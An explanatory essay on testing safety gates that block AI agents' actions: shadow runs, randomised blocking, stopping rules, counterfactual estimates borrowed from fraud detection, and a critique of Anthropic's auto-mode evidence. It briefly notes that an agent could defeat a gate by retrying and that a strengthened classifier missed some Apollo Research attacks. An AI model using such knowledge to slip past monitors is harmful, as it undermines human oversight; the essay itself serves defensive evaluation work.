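A gate can wait until a session's first flag to assign it to the blocking or non-blocking group, since blocking makes no difference before that. A team then has far fewer sessions to label. If the gate assigned all sessions, the team would need to label about 6,250 in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% in the share with a harmful action. If a harmful action runs in 16% of flagged sessions without blocking, the team would need only about 340 flagged sessions in each group for the same chance of detecting a fall to 8%. Those sessions may still take months to accumulate, and labelling them won't show harm in sessions that the gate never flagged.

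A session should stay in the group it was assigned to. Sometimes all sessions from one person or repository should share a group, because if a user adds a server to the trusted list after a block, that setting also changes the user's sessions in the other group. Wilson and colleagues had a similar worry, that doctors would learn from the alerts and treat the silent group differently. They enlarged the trial to allow for this, then found no sign that it had happened.

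Smith and colleagues' most useful discovery was that when a doctor changed an order because of an alert, the system stored only the new order, so the team could not document the original error. Steele and colleagues had been unable to record changed orders at all. Smith's team fixed this by capturing each order when it triggered the alert. A harness that logs only the commands it executes has the same fault, but the fault will not show up until blocking starts, because every proposed command runs in shadow mode.

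### Stopping rules for each site

Stopping rules need to apply to each department or customer separately. An earlier trial by Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, randomised 6,030 patients at six hospitals to a purely informational alert or usual care. Overall, 21.3% of the alert group and 20.9% of the usual-care group had bad outcomes. But at the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with an alert died, compared with 8.6% of those without one, according to Physician's Weekly.

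Those two hospitals had only 765 of the patients, so chance may have played a part. But because of that result, the ethics board refused to let the 2023 trial expand to non-teaching hospitals, even after an interim analysis at the teaching hospitals found no sign of harm. A gate that works well for a company's main engineering group could likewise cause trouble in a small team with unusual tools, and the company-wide average would not show it.

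One serious harm from a block, such as a delayed emergency repair, should be enough to stop the stage, as the four delayed treatments were in the Strom trial. Lesser problems need a numerical limit. If the team predicted from the rehearsal that 10% of wrong blocks would end in a failed task, it might stop when the lower 95% limit on the real share passes 20%. Nine failures in the first 25 wrong blocks would meet that condition. The team should decide in advance when to check, because checking after every block makes a false alarm more likely. The 2023 kidney trial had a set schedule of interim analyses and an outside safety board to read them.

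Some rules may never fire during this stage. Several of the rarer alerts in Smith and colleagues' pilot didn't occur in nine months. A rule that hasn't fired hasn't been tested in live blocking, so someone should review its first real blocks individually.

### What enforcement hides

Once a gate blocks an action, nobody finds out what the action would have done. Payment companies have the same problem with suspected fraud, because cardholders can't complain about a charge that never goes through. In the 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat explained how Stripe dealt with it. The company let a small random share of suspicious payments through and used them to represent the rest.

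In Manapat's example, a model flags 100,000 of a million payments, and the company lets 5% of the flagged payments through. Of those 5,000, 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent, so precision is 80%. Each payment let through represents 20 flagged payments, which implies that 80,000 of the 100,000 are fraudulent. The model missed another 10,000 fraudulent payments, so recall is 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%.

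Stripe then refined the method by letting through fewer payments with high scores, where fraud was nearly certain, and more near the threshold. Each payment let through counts as one divided by its chance of getting through. Varying the chance in this way reduces the losses but can make the estimates unstable, because a payment with a one-in-10,000 chance counts as 10,000 payments.

*Virtual Control Group* (2022) estimates the outcomes of blocked payments without letting fraud through. It treats these payments like people who don't answer a survey, and estimates their outcomes from similar payments whose outcomes are known. This is risky for a gate with a fixed threshold, because every allowed action scores lower than the blocked ones.

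Blocked actions are easier to label for an action gate than for a fraud model. The correct label depends on the policy and on what the user authorised, so reviewers can usually assign it without seeing the action's result. They can therefore still estimate the gate's precision from a random sample of blocked actions and its misses from a random sample of allowed ones. Users' complaints are a poor substitute for these samples, because users may not notice a wrong block if the agent recovered from it.

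Reviewers can't always tell what a command would have done, especially if it runs a script they haven't read. Replaying the blocked command in an isolated copy of the workspace can show them in many of these cases. It can also improve the estimate of harm in the cost rule, for example by showing that half of the blocked deletions would have removed only temporary files. The harness has to save the workspace's state at the time of the block, or the replay may test a different situation.

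Letting some flagged actions run gives the most direct evidence, but it is acceptable only when the harm is small. Suppose a gate flags 1,000 actions a month and the team lets 50 of them run. If each harmful action does \$50 of damage and half of the flags are right, the test causes \$1,250 of harm and avoids \$500 worth of wrong blocks. If each does \$5,000 of damage and 16% of the flags are right, the test causes \$40,000 of harm. Actions that are irreversible or affect other people should not be among those allowed to run.

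The random draw that decides whether a blocked action gets through should happen once per session. Manapat recommends this for payments because a fraudster may try the same card repeatedly, so the attempts aren't independent. An agent could also defeat the gate by retrying if every attempt had its own 5% chance of getting through. The log should record the gate's verdict, the chance of release and what the harness actually did.

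### Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic's evidence that auto mode prevents harm in live use is a comparison of flagged sessions. Among these, 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. "Serious" meant at least 7 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is about as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested.

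Users chose their own mode, and some, like Kunsman, keep manual approval for their most dangerous work. Sessions that touch production systems are also the most likely to be able to harm them, so the manual group could look worse even if auto mode prevented no harm.

The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, which would reverse the result. Nothing shows that the flagging rates differed this much, but Anthropic hasn't published them. It hasn't published the number of sessions either, so readers can't calculate a margin of error.

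The comparison may instead understate the benefit per action if Anthropic's auto mode sessions were longer. Auto mode lets agents work for longer without interruption, and a longer session has more opportunities for something to go wrong.

Research on kidney alerts is a reason for caution about comparisons of this kind. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* reports that seven of ten non-randomised studies found that alerts helped patients, while three randomised trials found less benefit and possible harm in some groups. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*. They found no reduction in deaths with alerts, although kidney injury was less likely to progress.

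The flagged sessions are therefore weak evidence on their own. They are consistent with the experiment in which auto mode blocked far more dangerous commands than testers refused, and that experiment is the better reason to think auto mode is safer than routine approval. Anthropic changed the default for Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026 and left Enterprise customers for later, which gave administrators time to prepare. It could have learned more from the rollout by first changing the default for a random half of accounts, which would have produced two comparable groups even if some users had switched back.

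### When to run the trial again

The results of a shadow run apply only to the agent, gate, policy and kind of work that were tested. *Persona Guardrail*, which describes a system in use at Uber, notes that companies frequently change their agents' prompts, tools, data sources and abilities, and that the guardrail's specification has to change with them. But edits happen too often to run a full trial after each one. Cloudflare, for example, handled 476 changes to its firewall rules in 60 days, or about one every three hours. The amount of testing should therefore depend on what the change could affect.

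| Change | What it can alter | Test before blocking on the new basis |
|---|---|---|
| New or retrained agent model | Proposed actions and reactions to blocks | New shadow run, rehearsal and random stage |
| New tool, department or kind of work | Actions the gate has never judged | Shadow run for that work only |
| New gate model, instructions or inputs | Any verdict | Replay, all harmful test cases, then a shadow run beside the old gate |
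| New threshold | Verdicts near the threshold | Recalculation from logged scores, then the random stage |
| New blocking policy | Which actions count as harmful | Fresh labels and replay, then a shadow run |
| New denial message or retry limit | What agents do after a block | Rehearsal and random stage |

A shadow run can't help with the last row, because shadow mode never sends a denial. Replay is a quick first test for changes to the gate itself. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) uses it to compare guards that check whether the facts behind an agent's action have changed. Every guard judges the same proposals, so differences in the agent's work can't explain differences in the guards' results.

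An improved gate needs to be tested on the old cases as well as new ones. After Anthropic strengthened a classifier following Apollo Research's attacks, the new version missed about 2% of the attacks that the old one had caught. A team that retested only the old version's failures would have seen the improvement but not the new misses.

The old gate can usually keep blocking while the new one runs in shadow mode. The new gate is then tested on agent behavior that the old gate's blocks have already affected. If the new gate would allow an action that the old one blocks, there is no record of what would have happened next, so these disagreements are worth replaying in a sandbox. When the agent changes, the old gate should also keep blocking, but its previous error rates no longer apply.

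A vendor may update a hosted model without notice, or the team's own work may drift over several months. Smith and colleagues planned to check every six months whether their alerts still matched the prescribing guidelines. A team can check its policy just as often, and run a fixed set of harmful and benign cases through the gate every week. If the verdicts on those cases suddenly change, something in the gate has changed, even if its settings page looks the same.
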